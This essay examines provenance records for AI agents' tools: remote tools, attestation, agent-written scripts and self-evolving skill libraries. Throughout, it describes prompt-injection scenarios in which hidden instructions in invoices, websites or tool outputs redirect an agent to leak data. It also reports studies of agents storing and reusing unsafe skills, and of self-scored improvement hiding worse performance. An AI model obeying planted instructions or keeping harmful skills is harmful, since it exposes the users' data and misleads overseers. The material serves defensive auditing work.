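Ratehouse needs careful testing because the correct answer changes with the exchange rate. If the tool accepts dates, the harness can request a conversion for a fixed past date, which should always give the same result. This might expose a hidden 1% margin, unless Ratehouse adds the margin only to current rates. It would not show whether Ratehouse has started to keep copies of the amounts. Users of postmark-mcp had the same problem, since their emails still arrived.

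### A signed record for the published program

Ratehouse could publish its source code and a container image, a single file that holds the program and nearly everything it needs to run. A signed provenance record would let the auditor confirm that the image came from that source, as with scantext. Many developers publish at least the source. Kraishan found that 79.4% of servers in the registry listed a usable GitHub address, and could fetch code for 66.3%. These figures include servers that people run themselves, so the share for hosted services may well be lower.

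The registry's own link between publisher and image is weak. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the registry checks that a label inside the image matches the server's name. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes how the registry skipped this check when the service storing the image refused requests because it had received too many. Publishers could therefore claim other people's images until version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw.

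Even with a perfect record of the image, Ratehouse could publish a trustworthy program and run a different one on the server that answers the agent. The overseer can avoid this by running the published image on the company's own computers, which makes the remote tool much like a package. The harness can then pin the image by digest, and the invoice amounts stay inside the company. The program would still need to download exchange rates.

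### Remote attestation

Some server processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and can sign a statement of what they loaded there. This is remote attestation. If Ratehouse offered it, a connection might work as follows:

1. As the processor loads Ratehouse's program, it computes a digest of it, known as a measurement.
2. The program creates a key pair for its encrypted connections and keeps the private key in protected memory.
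3. The harness sends a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
4. The harness checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the value expected for the published image. If everything matches, it sends the invoice amounts over a connection secured with that key.

The random number stops Ratehouse from reusing an old statement, and the key stops it from showing a genuine statement from one machine while another handles the invoices. The harness also needs an expected measurement to compare against, so attestation works best with a provenance record that connects the image to its source. Without that record, the auditor could tell that the program hadn't changed, but not what the program was.

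If Ratehouse changed the measured program, the harness would not connect. But Ratehouse could still change anything outside the measurement, such as the rates the program downloads or the settings it reads after it starts. If the published program sends the amounts to another company, attestation confirms only that the published program is running. The overseer also has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine, because researchers have extracted signing keys from such processors by tapping their connection to memory.

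The registry's documented entry for a hosted server has no standard place for this evidence, so an overseer would have to arrange with the operator to get it. That seems excessive for a currency conversion tool but could be worthwhile for an agent that sends out medical records.

### What Ratehouse could change unnoticed

Suppose that the harness keeps all five kinds of record and checks them before each call. Ratehouse then makes one of these changes:

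| Change | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The service moves to a new domain | The address |
| The tool description asks for bank details | The digest of the descriptions |
| The program keeps a copy of every amount | Remote attestation |
| The program adds 1% to every rate | Remote attestation, and perhaps a test query |
| Ratehouse's rate feed develops errors | None of them |
| A new owner buys Ratehouse and keeps the program running | None of them |

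The publisher's identity and the signed image don't appear in the right-hand column. They give the auditor a company to contact and a program to read, but both can stay the same when the running code changes.

On Monday the manager's harness had only the address and its log of calls. The auditor can still use the log to see which amounts reached Ratehouse, and can check the conversions against published rates for that day.

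### Is a contract enough?

Companies have used hosted payroll, email and banking services for decades without seeing their code. They rely on contracts, which can require the provider to protect data, announce changes and admit independent auditors, and which let the customer claim damages if the provider breaches them. Contracts can mostly take the place of provenance for remote tools too, when the company has chosen the provider and signed up with it. If the manager had a contract with Ratehouse, demanding remote attestation would add little.

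But the agent chose Ratehouse without anyone at the company being involved, and it began sending data to the server within minutes of finding it, perhaps without accepting any terms. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers required no authentication, so an agent could use them without opening an account. Chen and colleagues note that agents choose tools by their descriptions, which anyone can copy. The company may not know whom to sue. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman complains that such servers "skip vendor risk assessments", the checks a company makes before it buys from a new supplier.

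Technical records can't fill this gap by themselves. Even if attestation proved which program received the invoices, Ratehouse would still owe the company nothing. But a contract is hard to enforce without a record of what the agent sent and what it received.

The simplest remedy is to let the agent choose only among providers the company has already approved, and to have the harness ask a person about any other. The overseer can also limit what the agent sends. Ratehouse needs an amount and two currency codes, but not the supplier's name.

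The agent may not need a provider for exchange rates. Central banks publish daily tables, so the agent could download one, save a copy for the auditor and do the arithmetic on its own machine, probably with a script it had written.

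## What provenance can a tool have when the agent wrote it?

On Monday the invoice agent also wrote its own script, parse_invoices.py, to extract the supplier, date and total from each layout. Nobody published the script, so most of the checks on scantext can't be applied to it. But every line passed through the harness on its way from the model to the disk, so the harness could have recorded how the script was made in more detail than is available for most packages. However, nobody else could confirm that record, because the agent wrote the script, tested it and was its only user.

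### How agents make and keep tools

The pattern goes back to *Voyager* (2023), an agent that played Minecraft. It chose a task, wrote code to carry it out and had up to four attempts to get the code right. A separate call to a model judged whether the agent had completed the task. If so, the agent added the code to a library of skills for later tasks.

Later systems work on ordinary computers. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), Alita builds tools from other people's code by searching the web, cloning GitHub repositories, setting up an environment and running the result. It can then keep the tool as an MCP server. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita answered 75.15% of questions correctly on the first attempt on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

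Other tools, such as the parsing script, are more disposable. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent only a command shell and reminded it after each step to consider whether a new tool would help. For one bug, it wrote a script that printed library catalogue records in readable form and saved it in /tmp, a folder that many computers clear when they restart. With the reminders, the agent's success rate on 500 real software problems was 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher than without them, depending on the model.

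*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that keeps its skills and rewrites them when they fail. If it handled the invoices, the loop would go like this:

1. The agent looks in its library for a skill that fits the task. If there is none, it can write one.
2. It follows the skill and produces an answer. A judge, which is another call to a model, compares this with the correct answer. Say the agent has read "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter euros.
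3. The system goes through the log of the failed attempt and picks the skill most likely to be at fault.
4. It rewrites that skill's files, perhaps adding a rule about German numbers. If the skill has failed too often, the system writes a replacement.
5. It makes up a test case, runs the changed skill on it and has the judge mark the result. If the skill fails, the system restores the old version.
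6. It stores the changed skill, and the agent tries the invoice again.

The library grew from five basic skills to 41 on GAIA and 235 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. On new questions, the system scored 66.0% on GAIA and 38.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 52.3% and 17.9% for a version that couldn't rewrite its skills. But the agent never used most of the improved skills in the final GAIA test, so an auditor who found 41 skills would need a log of their use to know which ones mattered. The auditor would also need to treat a note that a skill "passed its test" with some care, since the system both sets and marks the test.

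### Self-written skills against curated ones

After reading about ClawHub, an overseer might ban outside skills and let the agent write its own, but this could reduce performance considerably. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with no skills, with human-curated skills and, for three of the agents, with skills the agent had written itself. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) made the same comparison on financial tasks. *Skill∞* (2026) used 83 of the SkillsBench tasks and added a fourth option, skills that a system writes and then optimises.

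The table shows the change from having no skill, in percentage points.

| Test | Self-written | Curated | Written and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | −8.1 | +18.2 | |
| SkillsBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 | +19.7 | |
| SkillsBench, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 | +24.8 | |
| *Knowledge or Calculator?* | +0.5 | +16.2 | |
| *Skill∞* | −2.6 | +10.9 | +15.2 |

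*SkillsBench* traced the losses to three causes. Agents failed to find the skills they had written, diverted effort from the task to writing skills, and followed confident instructions that were wrong. They also had to write the skills before attempting the task, so they had no failures to learn from.

Repeated revision seems to explain why some agent-written skills do better than others. The optimised skills in *Skill∞* beat the curated ones overall, but on nine finance tasks they reached 26.7%, against 37.8% for curated skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-created skills did better than no skills but worse than human-written ones.

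For an auditor, this means that the self-written skills worth keeping will often have the longest histories, and a record of a skill's first version may reveal little about its current one. Some systems already track revisions. *OpenKAGE* (2026) lets a group of agents share skills, but only the agent that wrote a skill may change it. It counts each skill's revisions, as well as its successes and failures, both in the current version and over the skill's lifetime. These counts help in deciding whether to keep a skill, but an auditor also needs to know what went into it.

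### The agent as author, builder and user

SLSA's checks work because different parties do different jobs. With the parsing script, one party does nearly all of them.

| Job | scantext | parse_invoices.py |
|---|---|---|
| Write the source | The maintainers | The agent |
| Turn it into a finished artifact | A hosted build service | The agent |
| Sign the record | The build service | The agent or the harness |
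| Decide whether the record is good enough | The overseer's policy | The agent, unless the harness checks |

It isn't obvious whether the source is the script or the manager's request. If it is the script, there was no real build, and the script doesn't meet SLSA's definition of source until a person has reviewed it. If it is the request, the model is the builder, and the source is one sentence that leaves almost every decision to the model. Treating the request as the source is more useful to an auditor, who will then ask what else went into the model.

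The signer is the part of a provenance record that the overseer can most easily change. If the agent signs, with a key in a file that its shell can read, the record is the agent's own account of its work. It might omit a web page that the agent copied from, or list tests that the agent never ran, and the signature would still be valid. This could happen without any bad motive, because models make mistakes about their own work and a hidden instruction on an invoice could determine what the agent puts in the record.

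The harness is a better source of provenance if it signs records somewhere the agent's commands can't reach. It wrote the model's output to disk and started the tests, so it can record both directly. SLSA Level 3 requires the same separation. A harness that runs under the same user account as the agent's shell wouldn't qualify, because the agent could probably read the signing key or alter the log.

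A record of what happened can be accurate without showing that an attacker influenced it. The TanStack records were accurate, but the attackers' code was running inside the build. Similarly, the harness might correctly record that the agent read invoice 14, wrote the script and ran three tests, when invoice 14 contained a hidden instruction to send the totals to another address. The auditor would have the invoice and the script, but would still have to work out that the hidden instruction had influenced the script.

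The harness can save the model's explanation of why it wrote the script, but only as a claim. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) warns against recording an agent's assertion as an independently verified result. It also requires each record to include the agent's version, because log contents change between versions.

### A record for the parsing script

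An in-toto statement could hold a record like this one, with an invented predicate type and shortened digests:

```
subject
  name:                parse_invoices.py
  digest (sha256):     c41d...08

predicateType:         agent-written tool, version 1

observed by the harness
  task:                turn the scanned invoices into a spreadsheet
  model:               provider's name and exact model version
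  harness:             name, version and digest of its settings
  written at:          2026-11-30T10:42:07Z
  previous version:    none
  read beforehand
    invoice-helper/SKILL.md            digest 77ab...3c
    supplier layouts, from a website   digest e90f...51
    text of 38 scanned invoices        digests in a separate list
    replies from Ratehouse             digests in a separate list
  parent tools
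    scantext 2.4.1                     digest 9f2c...e1
  tests run
    3 invoices, no errors              tests written by the agent

reported by the agent
  purpose:             extract supplier, date and total
  adapted from:        nothing
```

Most of these lines are there to be searched later. If researchers find that a certain model version often writes scripts that mishandle file names, the overseer can look up every script it wrote. If the layouts website turns out to have carried planted instructions, the overseer can find every tool that an agent wrote after reading it. The line for parent tools likewise lets the overseer find every tool derived from scantext. The digests help only if the harness also saves copies of what they refer to, since nobody can recover a web page from its digest.

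The list of what the agent read is the hardest part to interpret because the harness cannot tell which items influenced the script. An agent that has worked all morning may have read hundreds of pages. The list also leaves out whatever the model learned in training, which may well be the source of most of the script.

The line about tests names their author because whoever writes a test chooses what it checks. Processing three invoices without errors shows that the script ran, and perhaps that it suits three layouts. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a passing test checks only selected behaviour, and argue that success on the current task can't show that a retained change will help with later ones.

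*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a similar record for each run of an agent, a bill of materials that lists the relevant skills, their sources and versions, which of them were used, and how they depend on one another. The design combines mechanisms that already exist separately, and it requires a stable identifier for every run, skill, version and decision. *SkillFab* (2026) instead adapts practices from ordinary software development. In its demonstration, a platform recorded a request for a skill that detects the operating system, a commit with two files, an approved review and a certification. That process seems sensible for skills that many agents will share, but an automatic record is about as much as an overseer can expect for a script that may last an hour.

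### Why the agent can't write the same script again

A rebuilder can test a package's record by repeating the build, but this doesn't work for the parsing script. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a range of likely ones, so two runs on the same request soon diverge. Suppose the script is 2,000 tokens long and a second run has a 99.9% chance of matching each one. The chance of getting the same script is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The true chance is probably lower, because one different token changes the odds for every token after it.

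Some providers let users turn off the random choice, but small rounding differences between computers can still change the result. By the time an auditor asks, the provider may have withdrawn the model, and the layouts website may have changed. Vangala and Malik's agents rarely chose the same dependencies twice.

The harness therefore has to keep the script itself, since even a complete account of how the agent wrote it won't reproduce it. If the agent deletes its workspace and the harness has saved only the digest, the auditor could use the digest to identify a copy of the script, but not to recover its contents. A new script that handles the same invoices correctly would give the auditor some confidence in the spreadsheet, but it wouldn't show whether Monday's script also did something else.

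### Code that has lost its source

Suppose the agent found code for reading dates on a programmer's blog. It renamed the variables, removed the comments, which included the author's name and licence, and pasted the rest into its script. The script's digest matches no other file's. A bill of materials lists packages, so the borrowed lines don't appear in it. If the programmer later fixes a security flaw in the posted code, no update will reach the script, and no scanner will connect the script to the fix.

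*Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories* (Bi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn public code into skills. Software maps a repository, a ranking model picks out procedures that look reusable, and an agent rewrites each one as a skill. The new header has fields for a name, description, version, triggers and dependencies, but none for the source repository or commit. For example, a skill for animating mathematical proofs is labelled version 1.0.0, even though it was taken from an existing system called TheoremExplainAgent. The method also removes file paths and dependencies specific to the old repository, which makes the skill easier to reuse but its origin harder to guess.

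*EVOMAL* (2026) points out that defences which screen outside skills by name, text or signature miss harmful code that an agent has rewritten and stored as its own.

Provenance is easy to record when the agent copies whole files. If the agent clones a repository, as Alita does, the harness can record the address and commit before the agent changes anything. If the agent reads a blog, the harness should list the page among the material read before the script was written, and a program can then compare the script with each listed page. This comparison should catch close copies, but it would probably miss code that the agent translated from another programming language, and it can't catch code that the model reproduces from its training data.

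### Ken Thompson's compiler

A harder objection is that records about the script are beside the point if nobody can trust the thing that wrote it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made a similar case about compilers in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code that people can read into a program that a computer can run, and most compilers can compile their own source. Thompson described an attack that exploits this:

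1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the computer's login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source could spot this. So the attacker makes the compiler do a second thing: whenever it compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and deletes both changes from the source.

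The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one will carry the attack. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

When a model writes a script at a manager's request, the request is like the clean source, the model like the compiler, and the script like the program that comes out. Nobody can read a model's weights and rule out that it adds something harmful under certain conditions. Asking for the script again wouldn't help, because the same model would write it.

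But Thompson's attack stays hidden because almost nobody reads compiled programs. parse_invoices.py is plain Python, so anything the model put into it is visible in the source. An overseer who reads the script, or has someone else read it, is better placed to find harmful code than Thompson's programmers were. This advantage shrinks if the script is long, if a harmful line looks like an ordinary mistake, or if the reviewer is the same model that wrote it.

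Thompson's second step has a closer parallel in agents that keep a library of skills. If an agent reads its old skills when it writes new ones, a flaw in one skill can pass to the next and remain there after someone deletes the original skill. The flaw is at least visible in the text of each skill.

The standard reply to Thompson is to compare versions from independent makers. David A. Wheeler's method, published in 2005, compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its bytes will differ. The method then uses that result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and the process is repeatable, the second result will match the suspect compiler byte for byte. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to escape detection.

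Two models will almost never write identical scripts, so an overseer would have to compare what the scripts do. A model from another company could write a second parser from the same request, and the harness could run both on all the invoices. If three totals differ, a person can check those three. The harness should also compare which files each script opens and which addresses it contacts, because a script that leaks data can still fill in the spreadsheet correctly.

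This is worth doing for figures that matter, but it is a much weaker test than Wheeler's. A script that misbehaves only on certain invoices will pass if none of them is in the batch. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, as those in Churilov's study did when they invented the same package names. Both models may also follow planted instructions if they read the same website, so the second model should get the invoices and the request but nothing else the first model read.

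### Evidence of harm

The best-known tests come from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They built 25 cases, each around a different kind of software vulnerability, and gave each agent two similar tasks in a row. In one case, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and might write a tool to do so. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file.

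A model acting as judge rated an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafe across eight models. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but 76% was the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o. With 25 cases per model, one case changes a model's rate by four percentage points. The results table has no comparison with agents that start afresh each time, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from keeping tools.

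The unsafe cases fall into two groups of similar size. In 34.5% of all cases, the stored tool was itself vulnerable, and a scan could in principle have found the flaw. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool had not changed, but a record of its original task would at least let the harness detect that the new one was different.

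Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents build from other people's code. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The highest refusal rate among the six models was 7.28%, and GPT-4o refused only one sample. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to assess a project's safety first, refusals rose to about 69% for the two models they reported, but the agents would still have accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

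Even tools meant to improve safety can be unsafe. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write tools that detect dangerous actions. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, over 20% of these tools had vulnerabilities at first. A separate auditing agent reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's tools on programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's on financial ones. A model judged which tools were vulnerable, so it may have missed some of the same vulnerabilities as the auditor. Still, the result supports having someone other than the author check a tool before the agent stores it.

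*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces skills from the task that produced them to later tasks. In its opening example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends the project's private settings to a team address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak.

The researchers paired four agents with several methods for learning skills, making 21 combinations. Each combination went through 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each sequence were malicious, nine were harmless but related, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session where only the skill library remained. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Without saved skills, the agents caused almost no harm.

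The researchers planted the malicious tasks, which made up half of what the agents learned from. When they replaced these with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. An agent that does only ordinary office work should therefore face a much smaller risk than the headline results suggest. But a few malicious tasks may be enough to raise that risk. In two of the combinations, three malicious tasks raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

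Mao and colleagues also tried a provenance-based defence that gives each skill a lineage: its origin, revisions, audits and results in use. One model reads a new skill together with its lineage and marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but not add anything. The system later retires skills that have led to harm. On OpenClaw, this cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent's task completion rate also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version had a harm rate of 5.3% and a completion rate of 52.0%.

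An existing tool that hardens OpenClaw with fixed rules did about as well, with 4.7% harm and 60.0% of tasks completed. Each rate comes from 150 runs, so the harm rates of 4.0% and 4.7% differ by a single run. The agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of the final tasks with the lineage, compared with 24.7% with the fixed rules. That difference may matter more over months of use than over three tasks.

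Removing a bad skill may not be enough if the agent has already built others on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair those later skills, or on whether a repair holds once the agent starts learning again. Suppose parse_invoices.py turned out to misread German totals, and the agent had since copied its number-reading code into a payroll script. The overseer would have to find and fix the payroll script too, and could find it directly because its record would list parse_invoices.py as a parent tool.

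## Does a complete list of acquired parts show what the agent can do?

Suppose the manager's harness had kept perfect records on Monday. The auditor would have the digest and origin of scantext and every package it brought in, the invoice skill with each page it downloaded, Ratehouse's tool description with every call, and the parsing script with everything the agent read before writing it. These records would show what the agent added, where each part came from and who chose it, but the auditor would still have to work out what the agent can do with those parts. Several researchers have proposed longer lists to help.

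### Bills of materials for agents

An ordinary bill of materials would list scantext and the packages it needs. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) points out that the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, don't treat a skill as a component or show that one skill reuses another. The proposals for agents have confusingly similar names but fill different gaps.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) introduces the Agent Skill Bill of Materials, which lists each installed skill's name, version, format, digest, declared permissions (which Bhardwaj calls capabilities), required skills and known vulnerabilities. SkillFortify, a working tool, produces the list in CycloneDX format and gives each skill a trust score, weighted 0.3 for provenance, 0.3 for scan results, 0.2 for popularity and 0.2 for past security problems. An unsigned skill by an anonymous author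 could still score 0.7 out of 1, so an overseer should look at the parts of the score as well as the total.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a record that covers the whole deployed agent. The record links to ordinary bills of materials and adds the agent's tools and their side effects, how much the agent may do without approval, what it remembers, which credentials it holds and what the harness logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 open-source agents, 7 of which combined high autonomy with powerful tools. They then made 33 changes to these records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and a program identified the type of every change. The program only compared two versions of a record, so it would find no difference if an agent acquired a tool and nobody updated the record.

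*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes the Agent Bill of Materials. This proposal is at an earlier stage and consists of a specification with a schema, a program that checks whether a record fits the schema, and 12 small software tests.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic AIBOM" to mean a bill of materials that software agents compile, rather than a list of an AI agent's parts. These agents follow fixed rules and do not learn. One reconstructs the original software environment, another monitors which dependencies load as the software runs, and the last assesses whether a known vulnerability is exploitable there. Monitoring what loads would be the most useful part for the invoice agent, because an installer's list can include packages that never run.

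Skills need a similar distinction. The per-run list in *Harnessing Agent Skills* distinguishes between skills that were only installed, skills the harness showed to the model, and skills the model activated. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes that each skill's record also name the models the skill works with, and cites a finding that a mismatch between skill and model alone made task performance 15% worse.

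### Tools that are harmless alone

A list with a correct entry for every tool still doesn't show what the tools can do together. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. An agent with both can leak a file, which neither tool can do by itself.

The invoice agent has a less obvious pair of tools, since scantext can read a supplier's bank details and Ratehouse's tool accepts numbers. A hidden instruction on an invoice could make the agent submit the account number as the amount to convert. Both tools would work as documented and could have flawless provenance. On Monday the agent's shell and open internet connection offered easier ways to leak data, so this pair would matter most if the manager had blocked those and allowed connections only to Ratehouse's address.

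The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 60 tools make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. When the library in *Memento-Skills* grew from 5 skills to 235, the number of pairs went from 10 to 27,495.

Lin and colleagues argue that tool libraries grow and rarely shrink, because an agent that keeps whatever helps with its tasks has little reason to drop anything. When it does drop tools, it may drop the wrong ones. A tool that checks inputs or asks for permission slows the agent down, so a system that selects for speed and success will tend to discard it. Tool libraries don't always grow this way. Memento-Skills replaces skills that fail too often, and *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) found that a coding agent left to improve itself almost never wrote new tools and changed its own instructions instead.

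An overseer can find the obvious leaks without testing every pair of tools. The harness could label each tool by whether it reads private data, brings in outside content or sends data out, and ask for approval before one agent holds both a tool that reads private data and one that sends data out. That takes 60 labels instead of 1,770 tests. But most useful agents, including the invoice agent, need both kinds of tool. The harness would then have to check the calls themselves, for example by confirming that the amount sent to Ratehouse matches a total on an invoice. This method also finds only the combinations that somebody thought of in advance.

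### Sound skills that miss a winning move

Combining tools can also leave an agent less able than its list of skills suggests. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15 by 15 board. The game suits this because researchers can replay any position exactly, and a simple program can work out which moves are good.

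Three self-improving systems learned the game with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against the same opponents. Reflexion writes notes to itself. Voyager writes skills and a script that selects which skill to consult. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own strategy code. The researchers then froze each system and compared its moves on 1,876 fixed positions with and without the material being tested. Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine also played 20 games against a program that searches two moves ahead.

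All three systems gave the usual signs of progress: they stored more material, played differently and got higher scores. Reflexion's improvement came entirely from breaking the rules less often. A good move has to be legal, so:

share of good moves = share of legal moves × share of good moves among the legal ones

On the larger set of positions, Reflexion without notes played a legal move 49.8% of the time, and 16.0% of those moves were correct, for a score of 8.0%. With the most successful of its six sets of notes, it played a legal move 83.5% of the time, and 12.3% of those were correct, for a score of 10.3%. It had learned to avoid occupied points, but its choice among legal moves had become slightly worse.

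Voyager's failure is the more worrying one for an auditor. With its new skills, Voyager built a row of four stones with both ends open in all 20 games, which it had never done before. In every game it then reached a position where it could win in one move, but it missed the win and lost. The opponent also had a winning move in each of these positions, and Voyager's script checked whether to block before it checked whether to win. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they count as far fewer than 20 independent failures.

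Each skill involved was sound. A complete record would also have included the script, so the auditor would have had all the evidence. To find the fault, the auditor would still have needed to read the script together with the skills or run the whole system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine first improved its play on the fixed positions and then got worse:

| Version | Good moves on the larger set of positions | Wins in 20 games |
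|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 48.7% | 20 |
| OB-3 | 70.5% | 19 |
| OB-5 | 64.6% | 9 |
| OB-6 | 63.0% | 0 |
| OB-7 | 63.0% | 0 |

The score the system used to guide its own development rose from 150.4 for its first new version to 312.6 for OB-7. An auditor who had only the version history and these scores would have seen steady improvement. Even the fixed positions are an imperfect test, since OB-7 did better on them than the starting strategy but never won a game.

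This is one game with one underlying model, and Ban and colleagues have not tested whether the same failures occur in other kinds of work. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* provides some evidence from programming. Researchers gave a self-improving coding agent a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code. Without the tool, the agent raised its success rate on unseen C++ tasks from 11.1% to 22.2%. With it, the rate fell to 9.3%, because the agent spent its effort fitting the tool into its work. The tool would still have appeared as an added ability on any list of the agent's parts. The test covered only one model and one programming language.

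### Better at banking and more exposed to attack

A skill can also work as intended and still make the agent less safe. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) let agents in a simulated online bank learn from 22 ordinary tasks with no attacks. The agents learned through SkillOpt, which edits a written skill, or ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past successes and failures. Li and Zhu then froze what the agents had learned and tested each version. They ran the whole process three times with Qwen 3.7 Flash, for a total of 135 ordinary tests and 405 attacks per version. The attacks planted instructions in text returned by the bank's tools.

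| | Before learning | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Attacks in which the agent read the planted text | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded once the agent had read the text | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded overall | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Attacks that led to unauthorised account changes | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

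No attack succeeded unless the agent read the planted text, so the overall success rate is the second row multiplied by the third. For SkillOpt that is 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530. The agent had become slightly better at resisting the instructions it read, but it read them more often.

The cause seems to have been good advice in SkillOpt's skills, which told the agent to check past transactions and any files mentioned in a request before acting. An attacker could leave text in either place. A reviewer looking for malicious instructions in the skills would have found none. Their provenance would also have been clean, since the agent had learned only from harmless tasks.

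Exposure and unauthorised changes rose in all three repetitions with SkillOpt, but the overall attack rate rose in only two. ReasoningBank completed more tasks than SkillOpt without reading more planted text, so the danger depends on how an agent learns. It also depends on the model, since an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash read the planted text in all 135 attacks even without any learned skill, which left no increase to measure.

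A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, shows how a broken skill can look safe. Its stored procedures included tags designed for a web-browsing agent. In the banking harness, the model imitated the tags and wrote its actions as text instead of calling the bank's tools. It called no tools in 380 of 540 runs. The agent completed only 31.9% of ordinary tasks, and only 19.5% of attacks succeeded. When Li and Zhu removed the tags and changed nothing else, the agent completed 75.6% of tasks and 57.5% of attacks succeeded. An overseer who tested the skill in one harness and deployed it in another could therefore be badly wrong about its safety.

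### Permission manifests and static analysis

An agent's abilities can easily differ from what the origins of its parts suggest, so an overseer will also want evidence about behaviour. The easiest kind to produce is a permission manifest, in which an author lists what a tool or skill needs to access. The manifest is only the author's claim until the harness enforces it or someone checks the contents of the tool or skill against it.

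SkillFortify does such a check by static analysis, which means it doesn't run the skill. It searches the skill for signs that the skill needs any of eight kinds of resource, such as files, the network and the shell, and at which of four levels of access: none, read, write or admin. A web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. If the manifest allows less access than these signs imply, SkillFortify reports a violation.

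Bhardwaj proves that a skill without violations can't exceed its manifest, but the proof covers only the operations that the tool extracts from the skill. It doesn't cover commands that a script assembles while running, or how a model may interpret the instructions. For example, the invoice skill includes the instruction "download the latest supplier layouts from our website". It contains no web address or command, so the search might well find nothing, although any model would interpret it correctly.

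In a test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Bhardwaj generated all the skills and acknowledges that real benign skills would be harder to classify, because they often run programs and use the network for good reasons. The tool missed all eight skills that imitated the name of a company's internal package, because nothing inside such a skill reveals the imitation.

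Checking skills one at a time doesn't show what an agent can do by combining them. If one skill may read files and another may write to the network, an agent with both can leak files even though each skill stays within its manifest. Bhardwaj leaves the analysis of interacting skills to future work.

### Proof that a skill stays within its manifest

A stronger guarantee has to cover the model as well as the scripts. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out how to provide one. If D is the set of permissions in the manifest and T is the set that the agent requests or uses in a session, the aim is to prove that T ⊆ D in every session, meaning that nothing in T lies outside D. The method has three parts:

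- An analyser reads each script and works out the most it could possibly do. If the script builds and runs new code as it goes, the analyser assumes that it could do anything, and the skill fails.
- The harness sends every tool call through a single checkpoint, which rejects any call that needs a permission outside D.
- A solver searches for a sequence of calls that would change something without a matching approval in the log.

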